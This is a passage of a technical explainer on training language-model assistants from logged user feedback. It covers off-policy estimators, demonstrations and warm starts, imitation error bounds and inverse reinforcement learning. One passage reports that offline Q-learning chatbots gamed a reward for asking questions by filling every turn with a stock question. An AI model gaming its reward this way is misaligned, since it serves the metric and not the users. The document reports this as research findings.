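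Suppose the log contains one reply to each of three questions, with ratings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows how the values of three training objectives change with the policy's probabilities for these replies.

| Probabilities of the replies rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | DPM | Self-normalised | DPM with a baseline of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0 |
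| 1, 1, 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 | **0.13** |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | **0.90** | **0.13** |
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.003 | **0.90** | 0.001 |

DPM is highest when the policy repeats everything in the log. *Self-normalisation* divides the DPM estimate by the policy's average probability for the logged replies:

$$
\hat{V}_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,\pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi(y_t \mid x_t)}
$$

Now the reply rated 0.1 lowers the average, so the policy scores higher by avoiding it. But this objective also has a degenerate solution, shown in the last row. The policy can maximize the average by giving the top-rated reply even a tiny probability and the others none. It then never gives the reply rated 0.5, although that may be the best available answer to its question. To limit this problem, developers can stop training when results on separate validation data begin to fall.

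The *reward baseline* from the policy-gradient step repairs the lack of negative rewards. Subtracting the average rating of 0.5 gives the reply rated 0.1 a reward of −0.4, so training makes that reply less likely. Neither repair controls which replies become more likely instead, and they could be even worse than the one in the log.

The *doubly robust estimator* addresses this with a reward model, $\hat{r}$, which can score replies that are not in the log:

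$$
\hat{V}_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\big(r_t-\hat{r}(x_t,y_t)\big)\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x_t)} + \sum_{y}\pi(y \mid x_t)\,\hat{r}(x_t,y)\right]
$$

The second term is the reward model's forecast for the new version. The first term corrects that forecast using the model's errors on the logged data. In the refund example, suppose the reward model predicts approval of 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. Its forecast for the new version is 0.51. The model overrated A and underrated B, so the corrections of −0.02 and +0.14 bring the estimate to 0.63, the true value. The estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the propensities are correct, and the name refers to this double protection.

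A deterministic log removes half of this protection. If the log contained only reply A, the correction for A would lower the forecast from 0.51 to 0.49, but the error about B would remain. The accuracy of the estimate for unlogged replies then depends entirely on the reward model.

Reward models still helped considerably in the TED experiment. On the deterministic log, self-normalisation alone gained 0.67 BLEU. Adding a reward model raised the gain to 1.41, and adjusting the model's influence to reduce random error raised it to 2.02. The reward model's predictions for single sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average, but most of these errors cancelled out over the whole dataset.

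### Rating a database query

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (2018), Lawrence and Riezler moved from simulated rewards to human ones. Their system translates questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public geographical database. Most people can't read the query language, and counting 951 hotels to check an answer is impractical. The researchers therefore converted each query into simple statements about what it searched for, such as the town and the kind of place, and asked people to mark each statement right or wrong.

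The parser was first trained on 2,000 questions with correct queries. It then produced its most likely query for each of another 1,000 questions. Five of these queries were invalid. Nine recruited people judged the other 995, one person per query, by marking statements about each query as correct or wrong. This took 16.4 seconds per query on average, and 531 queries had every statement marked correct. When a statement was marked wrong, the query tokens it described got a reward of 0 and the others kept a reward of 1, so the parser could learn from the correct parts of a faulty query.

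The researchers also simulated feedback on 22,765 queries by comparing each with the correct query. The table shows the gains in F1, a measure of correct answers, over the parser's starting score of 57.45 out of 100.

| Training on the log | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training on fully correct queries | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| One reward per query | +0.59 | +4.35 |
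| One reward per token | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| One reward per token, self-normalised | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The best method beat simple supervised training significantly on both logs. On the large log, however, keeping only the correct queries achieved most of the gain, so any more elaborate method should have to beat that baseline.

It is less certain that self-normalisation helped, since the improvement over unnormalised token rewards was not statistically significant. The denominator covers the whole log, so recomputing it at every training step is impractical for a neural network. Lawrence and Riezler instead computed it from an earlier version of the parser and refreshed it four times per pass through the data. Between refreshes, the denominator is constant, so it changes the size of each training step but not its direction. They acknowledge that self-normalisation loses its formal justification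 when done this way.

About 90% of the corrected errors in the human experiment involved the wrong database label. The original parser, for example, searched for florists under "landuse: retail", while the improved one searched under "shop: florist". The parser probably learned such corrections from other logged questions where the right label appeared, as the conjecture about shared words predicts. The experiment is encouraging for deterministic logs, but its participants had agreed to fill in forms, and a hurried map user would leave much less detailed feedback.

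### Learning from laughter and sentiment

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots online and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. After collecting the logs, they defined rewards from the text, so users didn't have to fill in anything. They rewarded positive sentiment, long conversations and laughter, counting each "ha" to measure the laughter.

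The chatbots used *Q-learning*, which predicts the total future reward of each possible next word and favours the word with the highest prediction. This is dangerous with a fixed log. Suppose ten words are all worth 0.5 and each prediction is off by 0.2 in a random direction. The highest prediction will almost certainly be 0.7, so the system picks a word because its value is overestimated. In a video game, the system would try the choice and discover the mistake, but it can't do that with a fixed log. The chatbots also had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, so there were many more predictions that could be too high.

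The main remedy was a KL penalty that discouraged the policy from moving away from a language model trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. In earlier examples, the penalty guarded against a faulty reward. Here it also kept the policy near ordinary language, where the log is more likely to contain evidence. A second remedy was to run the network several times with random parts switched off and use the lowest result, which made the predictions pessimistic.

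Ninety paid participants chatted with the trained bots and rated five qualities on seven-point scales. Plain Q-learning scored a total of 11.9, and adding only pessimistic predictions didn't help (11.1). The versions with a KL penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7. Plain Q-learning had exploited the reward for asking questions by filling every turn with phrases like "where did you say to me?".

A footnote reports that the trained bots drew more positive reactions from users than the language model they started from, but did not get better quality ratings. The KL penalty prevented the damage that offline training would otherwise have done, and the rewards made the bots more cheerful without improving the conversations.

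The researchers also trained a separate bot on each reward. The bot trained on sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.4, while the one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals are a more scalable source of rewards than votes, which users rarely gave. But the margins of error were about 1.5 points, and the second-best bot, at 14.7, was rewarded for asking questions, a reward that does not depend on the user's reaction.

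In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the approach with 45,179 pairs, after removing profanity and invalid messages. In 600 ratings from 80 new participants, the method again did significantly better than existing offline methods.

### Fixed logs or fresh replies?

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) favoured logs for dialogue partly because an untrained system would talk nonsense to people for a long time. This argument is much weaker now that chatbots start from models that already write fluently. Developers who train from logs can still test a system before release and reuse the data, as Jaques and colleagues did when they trained on eight different rewards from the same conversations.

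Some recent methods avoid propensities by using the words of the feedback. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026), a language model rewrites the original answer, as in the user-guided rewrites described earlier, but first turns the user's objections into rules. It is instructed to ignore messages that change the subject and to phrase each rule as something to do. How likely the old system was to give the original answer doesn't matter, because the rewrite replaces that answer. But no user has rated the rewrite, so the developers have to trust the model that produced it.

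*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps the original replies and trains a model to produce each reply given the request and the feedback. The model learns to associate a bad reply with feedback such as "this is wrong", so training on that reply doesn't make it more likely when the model is asked for a good one. After this offline stage, the model writes new replies conditioned on positive feedback, receives fresh feedback on them and trains again. Developers can choose how many training steps to take between rounds, from a few, which makes updates nearly continuous, to many on fixed data.

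A system can train on new replies without showing them to users if a reward model scores them. WildReward built a reward model from logs and used it to score new replies during training, which worked better than using replies collected beforehand. Scoring new replies this way amounts to using the second term of the doubly robust estimator without the first, so no user feedback corrects the reward model when it overrates a new kind of reply.

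Frequent releases can help correct the reward model's errors. The coding assistant Cursor, for example, updates about every five hours. If the reward model overrates a reply, users soon see the reply and react, and the next update can take their reactions into account. Some users have to receive the bad reply first, which may be acceptable for a coding suggestion that the programmer will check anyway. A wrong promise of a refund is more expensive, and the customer may not discover it until several updates later.

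Lawrence and colleagues describe a compromise in which an operator samples outputs at random for a small share of traffic and shows everyone else the most likely output. The sampled part of the log has known propensities, so the operator can use it to evaluate new versions. But in their simulations with 10,000 sampled translations, the estimates differed from a new system's true BLEU score by about 1 to 8 points, depending on the method and dataset. Training improved scores by only about 1 or 2 points, so an operator relying on these estimates could easily have mistaken a worse system for a better one. The operator would still need an A/B test before replacing the old version.

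## What does a warm start from demonstrations achieve, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that a system gives. A new assistant that never gives a good reply never receives a reward, and it has no useful log to learn from. A warm start first trains the assistant to imitate good replies, so that some of its own early replies receive a reward.

### Why rewards are rare at the start

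Suppose a question has one correct answer, ten words long, and the assistant picks each word at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. It gives the correct answer with probability $(1/1000)^{10} = 10^{-30}$. At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take about 30 trillion years. Until then, every answer scores 0, and so the average score is 0. The multiplier in the policy-gradient step, $r - b$, is therefore also 0, and the assistant learns nothing.

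Suppose demonstrations have taught the assistant to pick each word correctly 80% of the time. It gets a ten-word answer entirely right with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, or about once in nine attempts. Each success makes the correct answer more likely, which brings more successes. If training raises the accuracy per word to 90%, the assistant succeeds about once in three attempts.

| Chance of getting each word right | Attempts per success, 10 words | Attempts per success, 100 words |
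| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (random) | $10^{30}$ | $10^{300}$ |
| 50% | 1,024 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 80% | 9 | 4.9 billion |
| 95% | 1.7 | 169 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Long answers need a much better start than short ones. The table exaggerates the difficulty, since most questions have many good answers and a reward can give partial credit, but even a million correct answers would only raise the random assistant's chance to $10^{-24}$. Kreutzer, who led the 2020 objection, accepts this point. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) write that all the methods they tested would fail from scratch, because a random policy would never produce a translation with a reward above zero.

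Demonstrations work because supervised fine-tuning can make an answer likely even if the assistant would never have found it by itself.

A deployed system has another reason to start well. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a cold-start problem in which a poor assistant learns slowly because it rarely succeeds, and its failures discourage people from using it. A warm start doesn't make users react more often, though. If users give a heart to one correct answer in a thousand, an assistant that is right once in nine attempts will receive a heart about once in 9,000 attempts.

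### Old logs or new demonstrations

Besides expert demonstrations, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a warm start from an old system's logs. They train the first policy on those logs, then each later policy on its predecessors' logs.

Training on logs doesn't require anyone to write new demonstrations. But an assistant that imitates an older assistant's logged replies will also copy its mistakes, unless developers use the feedback to decide which replies to imitate. Imitation helps most when the old system's output contains information that the new one lacks. At eBay, for example, a general translator improved by six BLEU points after training on product titles translated by a production system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend testing a learning method on logs of different sizes and from better and worse systems, because the quality of the starting policy depends on both.

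Experts can demonstrate things that the old system never did. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, its log will have no conversations about cancelling one, so someone has to write them unless human agents have already handled such requests.

### From examples to corrections to feedback

How much does each kind of supervision contribute? Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, trained an assistant to book cinema tickets in three stages:

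1. In *supervised training*, the assistant imitated 100,000 example conversations. Labels at every turn gave the customer's wishes so far and the correct next action. A program had generated the conversations, and people had rewritten them in natural language.
2. In *correction*, the assistant held its own conversations. After each turn, an expert user corrected its record of the customer's wishes, such as the film, the date and the number of tickets. The researchers added these conversations to the examples and repeated the supervised training.
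3. In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant received one verdict at the end of each conversation. A success earned 15 points, a failure earned none, and every turn cost one point.

After supervised training, the assistant identified the customer's whole request 84.6% of the time on a fixed test set. In live conversations, which included phrasings it had never seen, the rate fell to 50.5%. Corrections to 500 conversations raised it to 67.5%.

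Without the earlier stages, reinforcement learning still had a very low rate of successful bookings after 10,000 conversations. Reinforcement learning directly after supervised training did improve the success rate, but the assistant mostly learned to handle the easy bookings. It did better on difficult ones if it had received corrections first.

Crowdworkers then read 100 conversations from each version and rated every turn from 1 to 5. The average was 3.99 after supervised training, 4.38 after corrections to 1,000 conversations and 4.60 after reinforcement learning. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the corrections, but they also took far more work. The example conversations averaged 8.4 turns, so an expert correcting 1,000 conversations of that length would have to check about 8,400 turns, while reinforcement learning needs only one judgement per conversation.

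Despite the paper's title, both interactive stages used a simulated user instead of people. The simulator had the exact details of the correct tickets, so its corrections were always right, and it counted a booking as a success only if every detail matched. A real customer might praise the assistant and notice the wrong date a week later. The results show how much perfect corrections help, but not how many corrections real people would have to make.

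### Do an imitator's mistakes multiply?

Liu and colleagues added corrections because an imitator's mistakes can lead it into situations that its demonstrations don't cover. A good service agent rarely looks up the wrong order, so the shop's demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from that mistake. One mistake can therefore lead to others, which researchers call *compounding errors*.

Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 1% of turns. If it recovers at once, it will spend an average of 0.2 turns of a 20-turn conversation in error. If the first mistake spoils every turn after it, the average is about 2.0 turns. In a 40-turn conversation, the averages are 0.4 and 7.2. Doubling the length of the conversation therefore doubles the number of turns in error if the assistant recovers, but nearly quadruples it if the assistant doesn't.

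Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the classic bound on this damage:

$$
J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; R \, H \, L
$$

The left side is how much expected reward the imitator $\hat\pi$ loses compared with the expert $\pi^\star$. $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $L$ is the imitator's average error rate per step in situations that the expert reaches. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". If each step can earn at most one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with $H^2$.

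Corrections during the imitator's own conversations can improve this. The bound for DAgger, an algorithm that works this way, can replace $R$ with a smaller number, the most harm that a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. That harm is small if the worst mistake is to ask for an order number twice, but large if the assistant can send money to the wrong account.

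Foster and colleagues show that demonstrations alone can do better than the classic bound suggests. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, and limited the chance of any departure from the expert in a whole conversation instead of the error rate per turn. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss is then at most about

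$$
J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}
$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could learn. Suppose the assistant departs from the expert somewhere in 2% of conversations. It can then lose at most 2% of the maximum reward, however long the conversations are. With one point per step, the loss grows in proportion to length instead of its square. Foster and colleagues also prove that live corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies.

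The result requires one set of parameters for all steps, which language models have. The model must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. That second condition would fail in the shop if human agents used an order screen that the assistant couldn't see. Human agents also vary their replies, and when experts vary, growth with the square of the length can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

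In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss. Language generation results were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues still expect live corrections to help in practice, and think current theory is too coarse to explain why. In the ticket-booking experiment, some of the benefit probably came from the new phrasings, which would have confused the assistant even without earlier mistakes.

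### Cheaper demonstrations

These bounds compare an imitator with its expert, so they don't guarantee good performance if the expert is poor. Reinforcement learning can outperform its demonstrator. In *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations*, Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen (2020) tested how well it could perform with demonstrators that were cheap to build. Their assistant helped simulated travellers book hotels, trains and taxis, and chose among 300 actions at each turn.

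The assistant used Q-learning, which predicts the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in situation $s$. The researchers put the demonstrator's conversations into its training data and added a penalty for disagreeing with the demonstrator's action $a_E$:

$$
\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)
$$

The margin $\ell$ is 0 for the demonstrator's own action and, in one version, 0.8 for any other. If the assistant assigns a value of 5.0 to the demonstrator's action and 4.5 to the best alternative, the penalty is 4.5 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 0.3. If the alternative's value is 4.0, there is no penalty. The assistant can still learn to choose another action if the rewards for it are high enough.

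The researchers trained three demonstrators on human conversations. The first predicted the exact next action. The second predicted only whether the reply should give information, ask for it or do something else. The third judged whether a reply suited the traveller's last message. It needed no labels because it learned from plain transcripts, with the real replies as good examples and randomly swapped replies as bad ones.

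| Demonstrator | Labels people had to supply | Successful bookings | After adapting the demonstrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 11.9% | Not applicable |
| Predicts the exact action | Every action in detail | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Predicts the type of action | Three broad types | 85.0% | 92.9% |
| Judges whether a reply fits | None | 86.8% | 91.0% |

The demonstrator that predicted exact actions matched the human's choice only 21.5% of the time. It succeeded in 61.0% of bookings when it ran the conversations itself, compared with 91.7% for the assistant that learned from it. The last column shows results when the demonstrator first practised on the simulator and learned from its own successful conversations.

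Transcripts from other services were less reliable. With demonstrators trained on conversations about films, restaurants, taxis, flights and hotels, the version with broad labels still reached 85.0%, but the version without labels reached only 26.6%. Adapting the demonstrators raised these figures to 91.0% and 68.9%.

Unlabelled transcripts were enough as demonstrations here partly because the assistant also trained for 2.5 million steps with a simulator that could check whether each booking was correct. A system of hand-written rules succeeded every time in the same simulator. A shop would have far fewer conversations and a much less reliable reward. The transcripts also contained human expertise, since people had written the replies.

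### Does the reward still matter after a warm start?

A warm start may determine so much of a system's behaviour that later rewards hardly change it. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated a translation model choosing one word from a vocabulary of 30,715. The correct word earned 2 points, the other words the model ranked highly earned 1, and all remaining words earned 0. After 100,000 steps, the correct word became the most likely choice only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps.

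The translation model samples a low-ranked word so rarely that it seldom receives the higher reward. It keeps receiving one point for its top-ranked words, which become more likely. In a real translation model, when the top-ranked word was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Choshen and colleagues then trained a full translation system with rewards based on translation quality, which raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, BLEU rose to 30.72. They suspect that much of the improvement came from making the system's most probable words even more probable, which can raise BLEU without any information from the reward.

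If this were always true, user feedback would be nearly useless after a warm start. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suspected that the system had little left to learn because its rewards came from the same kind of text as its demonstrations. In their own tests on familiar text, the best method gained only about half a BLEU point. They then moved a translation system to an unfamiliar collection of texts.

| Training on the new texts | BLEU |
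| --- | --- |
| None | 20.35 |
| The same reward for every translation | 20.35 |
| A reward based on quality | 22.62 |
| A reward based on quality, minus the average reward | 24.53 |
| Rewards for five translations of each sentence | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human translations | 29.38 |

Here the reward clearly mattered, and subtracting the average reward as a baseline made it more effective. But demonstrations still worked better. The best method that learned from a score for one translation per sentence, as it would with users, achieved about half the gain of supervised fine-tuning. The rewards were also unrealistically accurate, because a program computed them by comparing each translation with a human translation.

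This suggests that the shop should pay for demonstrations of replies the assistant would almost never write, and use feedback to choose among replies it already gives fairly often.

### Large models that skip demonstrations

Pretraining on large amounts of text has changed how much of a warm start developers need to provide themselves. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning after pretraining, with no demonstrations in between. The reward came from programs that checked the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems. R1-Zero became good at hard problems, but its reasoning was often difficult to read and mixed languages.

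DeepSeek therefore started training its main model, R1, with several thousand demonstrations. After a round of reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 further examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own models, and then applied reinforcement learning again. The number of examples has grown since InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts, but people now write a much smaller share of them.

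R1-Zero shows that developers can skip demonstrations when the pretrained model already finds some correct answers and a program can check them. R1-Zero did not start from a random policy, because its pretraining text included many problems that people had solved. The shop could use the same approach for calculating refunds, but not for writing apologies, because it has no program to check whether an apology is good.

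### When experts and users disagree

Demonstrations can also keep a system from improving if experts and users want different things. Suppose the shop's managers think that reply A satisfies 50% of customers and reply B 45%, but B actually satisfies 55%. An assistant that starts from the managers' estimates will give reply A. Customers' reactions will confirm that A satisfies 50%, so the assistant is unlikely to try B.

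Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) prove in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* that this can happen even to an algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain options. In their example, the time before it first tries the better option can grow exponentially as the difference between the options shrinks. With the shop's numbers and about 1,000 expert judgements, the delay would be roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000 customers, ignoring constant factors. Without the warm start, the algorithm would lose much less.

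Their remedy is to learn how much weight the experts deserve. The system gives a small share of users a random option, so that it can estimate the results of other policies by inverse propensity scoring. It then trains several policies, each of which minimises a different mixture of two costs:

$$
\lambda \times \text{(cost according to users)} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{(cost according to experts)}
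$$

The system uses the $\lambda$ whose policies would have served users best so far. The candidates include 0, where the system learns only from experts, and 1, where it learns only from users.

Expert examples are very valuable when experts and users agree, because an expert can score every option while a user reacts to only one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one expert example is worth $K/\varepsilon$ user reactions, where $K$ is the number of options and $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices made at random. With ten options and 1.25% random choices, that is 800 reactions.

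The adaptive method was tested with simulated feedback on 524 datasets. When experts and users agreed, a policy trained only on the expert examples was hard to beat. When the experts always recommended a wrong option, ignoring them worked best, and the adaptive method did slightly worse because it had to learn to ignore them. When a quarter of the expert labels were wrong in this way, the adaptive method did best.

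These tasks had a fixed list of options, whereas an assistant can write far more replies than anyone could list. The method also requires developers to decide in advance whose judgement counts. Zhang and colleagues treat users as the authority on which articles to recommend, and professional translators as the authority on translations. For the second case, they give a separate algorithm that keeps a growing number of user ratings from outweighing a fixed number of expert examples, but they tested only the first case.

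### Can users write the demonstrations?

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used programmers' corrections as demonstrations to train a code-completion assistant at the Chinese cloud provider Tencent Cloud. More than 10,000 people used the assistant each day and made an average of 273 requests each.

When a programmer pauses, the coding assistant suggests code to insert at the cursor. *Echo* records the text before and after the cursor and tracks what the programmer writes between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes the code written there as a demonstration of what the assistant should have suggested. It uses language models to shorten the demonstration to a single step and to check it for errors, passwords and personal data.

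The researchers also removed many very short completions, which the assistant already handled well, and unusual edits such as large pasted blocks. In the set of 50,000 examples, they included one empty completion for every ten others so that the assistant would learn when to suggest nothing. They then used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward or reinforcement learning.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. In a separate experiment with Python, accuracy generally improved as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000.

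These are the company's own figures, and the five-month comparison includes repeated changes to the data pipeline. Acceptance can also rise if an assistant withholds low-confidence suggestions. The assistant's share of all new code rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so part of the improvement may reflect fewer or shorter suggestions. Dong and colleagues also warn that a programmer's final code may be a quick fix rather than a good solution.

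Part of the 2020 objection nevertheless doesn't hold for this experiment. The programmers had to finish the code anyway, so their demonstrations took little extra work, and 50,000 examples is less than 2% of the requests the assistant received in a day. But the method depends on users who could do the work themselves and have to deal with the consequences. The shop's service agents are such users if they edit the assistant's drafts before sending them. Its customers can complain about a reply, but they can't write a correct one because they don't know what the refund policy allows. A language model can rewrite the reply in response to a complaint, but then the demonstration comes from the model and not the user.

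### Who has to supply the supervision?

The supervision that Kreutzer and colleagues objected to varies a great deal in cost, as the table shows.

| Source | Who supplies it, and with what skill | Amount used | When more is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old system's log | Nobody has to write anything new | Depends on the log | Each version adds to it |
| Expert demonstrations | Contractors or service agents who can write a good reply | About 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT | When products, rules or questions change |
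| Corrections at every turn | Experts who can follow a conversation and repair it | 500 to 1,000 conversations in Liu and colleagues' simulation | When a new version makes new mistakes |
| Unlabelled transcripts | Staff who have already done the job | About 11,500 conversations from other services in Gordon-Hall and colleagues' study | When the service changes |
| Users' edits | Users who can do the task themselves | 50,000 examples for *Echo* | They accumulate as people work |

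Kreutzer and colleagues were right that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for demonstrations. A new service with no archive of human answers and no expert users will have to pay for them, and pay again when its rules change, because an assistant trained on the old examples will give outdated answers.

A warm start that teaches the assistant to imitate the agents also does not determine what the reward should be, because demonstrations include no scores for accuracy, speed or politeness. The shop still has to choose what to reward, or try to infer a reward from the same demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.

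## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover the reward, and what must people supply?

When a customer with two open orders asks "Where is my order?", the shop's service agents usually ask which one the customer means. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain many such choices in the agents' transcripts. The shop could then train its assistant on this reward, or use it to pick the best of several draft replies.

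### From perfect experts to inconsistent ones

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. If the expert answers a message $x$ with the reply $y_E$, the reward has to satisfy

$$
r(x,y_E) \ge r(x,y) \quad \text{for every other reply } y
$$

A reward of zero for everything satisfies this condition, because it makes every reply equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the expert's choice much better than the alternatives.

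The condition also works badly for experts whose choices vary. Suppose the agents ask the clarifying question 75% of the time and guess which order the customer means the other 25%. If both replies are optimal, they must have the same reward, so the agents don't care which one they send. But the agents ask three times as often as they guess, which is evidence that they think asking is better.

The *maximum-entropy* form of IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, makes use of this evidence. It assumes that people choose better replies more often, but not always. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a version for language models:

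$$
\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}
$$

This policy also maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here $\beta$ describes how inconsistent the expert is, and an expert with a $\beta$ close to 0 almost always picks the best reply. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ describes what the expert would do if every reply had the same reward.

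IRL then chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. With $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters and $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy, the objective is

$$
\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi^E(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_{r_\phi}(y \mid x)\big]
$$

The name comes from the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether a reply asks a question. Maximising this objective is then equivalent to finding the most random (highest-entropy) policy whose average features match the expert's.

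### The value of a clarifying question

Let the reward be $w$ for asking and 0 for guessing. If the reference policy gives both replies equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the formula becomes

$$
P(\text{ask}) = \frac{e^w}{e^w + 1} = 0.75
$$

This gives $e^w = 3$, so the weight on asking is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If the 75% comes from 100 transcripts, a 95% confidence interval for the weight is about 0.65 to 1.55. With 10,000 transcripts, the interval is about 1.05 to 1.14.

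More transcripts would not test the assumptions behind the calculation, however. Each row of the next table fits the 75% exactly.

| Assumption about the agents | Inferred weight on asking |
| --- | --- |
| $\beta$ = 1, and they would ask half the time by default | 1.10 |
| Twice as consistent ($\beta$ = 0.5) | 0.55 |
| $\beta$ = 1, but they would ask 60% of the time by default | 0.69 |
| $\beta$ = 1, but they would ask 75% of the time by default | 0 |

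An agent who is twice as consistent asks just as often with half the reward. In the last row, the agents may be following a script, and their behaviour is no evidence that asking is valuable.

Like paid comparisons, the transcripts can't show how good either reply is in absolute terms. Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^5$, which leaves the fraction unchanged, and the added number can differ from message to message.

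### Learning without listing every reply

The example has two replies, but a real assistant has far too many for anyone to compute the sum in the denominator. The adversarial form of IRL avoids the sum by sampling replies from the policy. If $Z(x)$ stands for the denominator, taking logarithms gives

$$
\beta \log \pi_r(y \mid x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)
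$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reward, so it can be left out. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ equals the highest value that any policy can achieve for expected reward minus the KL penalty. Substituting this for the sum gives the objective in Zeng and colleagues' survey, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations:

$$
\max_\phi \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D},\; y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]
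$$

The reward model tries to score demonstrations above the policy's replies, while the policy tries to write replies that score as well as the demonstrations. Training alternates between them:

1. The current policy writes a reply $y'$ to each message in the demonstrations.
2. The developers update the reward model to score each demonstration $y$ above the policy's reply:
$$
\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\phi\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y')\big)\big]
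$$
3. They update the policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward:
$$
\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi_{t+1}}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
$$
4. They return to step 1 with the new policy.

Step 2 uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but nobody compares the replies. The method assumes that the demonstration is always better than the assistant's reply. If an agent guessed and the assistant asked a question instead, the method labels the guess as the better reply.

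For the clarifying question, the gradient of the max–min objective with respect to $w$ is the rate at which the agents ask the question minus the rate at which the policy asks it. With a step size of 4, $w$ is about 1.10 after three rounds.

| Round | Weight on asking | How often the policy asks | Gap to the agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0 points |
| 1 | 1.00 | 73.1% | 1.9 points |
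| 2 | 1.08 | 74.6% | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 1.09 | 74.9% | 0.1 points |

Step 2 adds the logistic function $\sigma$ because the reward model could otherwise keep raising the difference between the scores without limit. The function also changes the result. In this example, small updates with the logistic loss settle at a weight of 0.55 and a policy that asks only 63% of the time. The logistic loss gives more importance to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, which here are the pairs where the agent guessed and the assistant asked.

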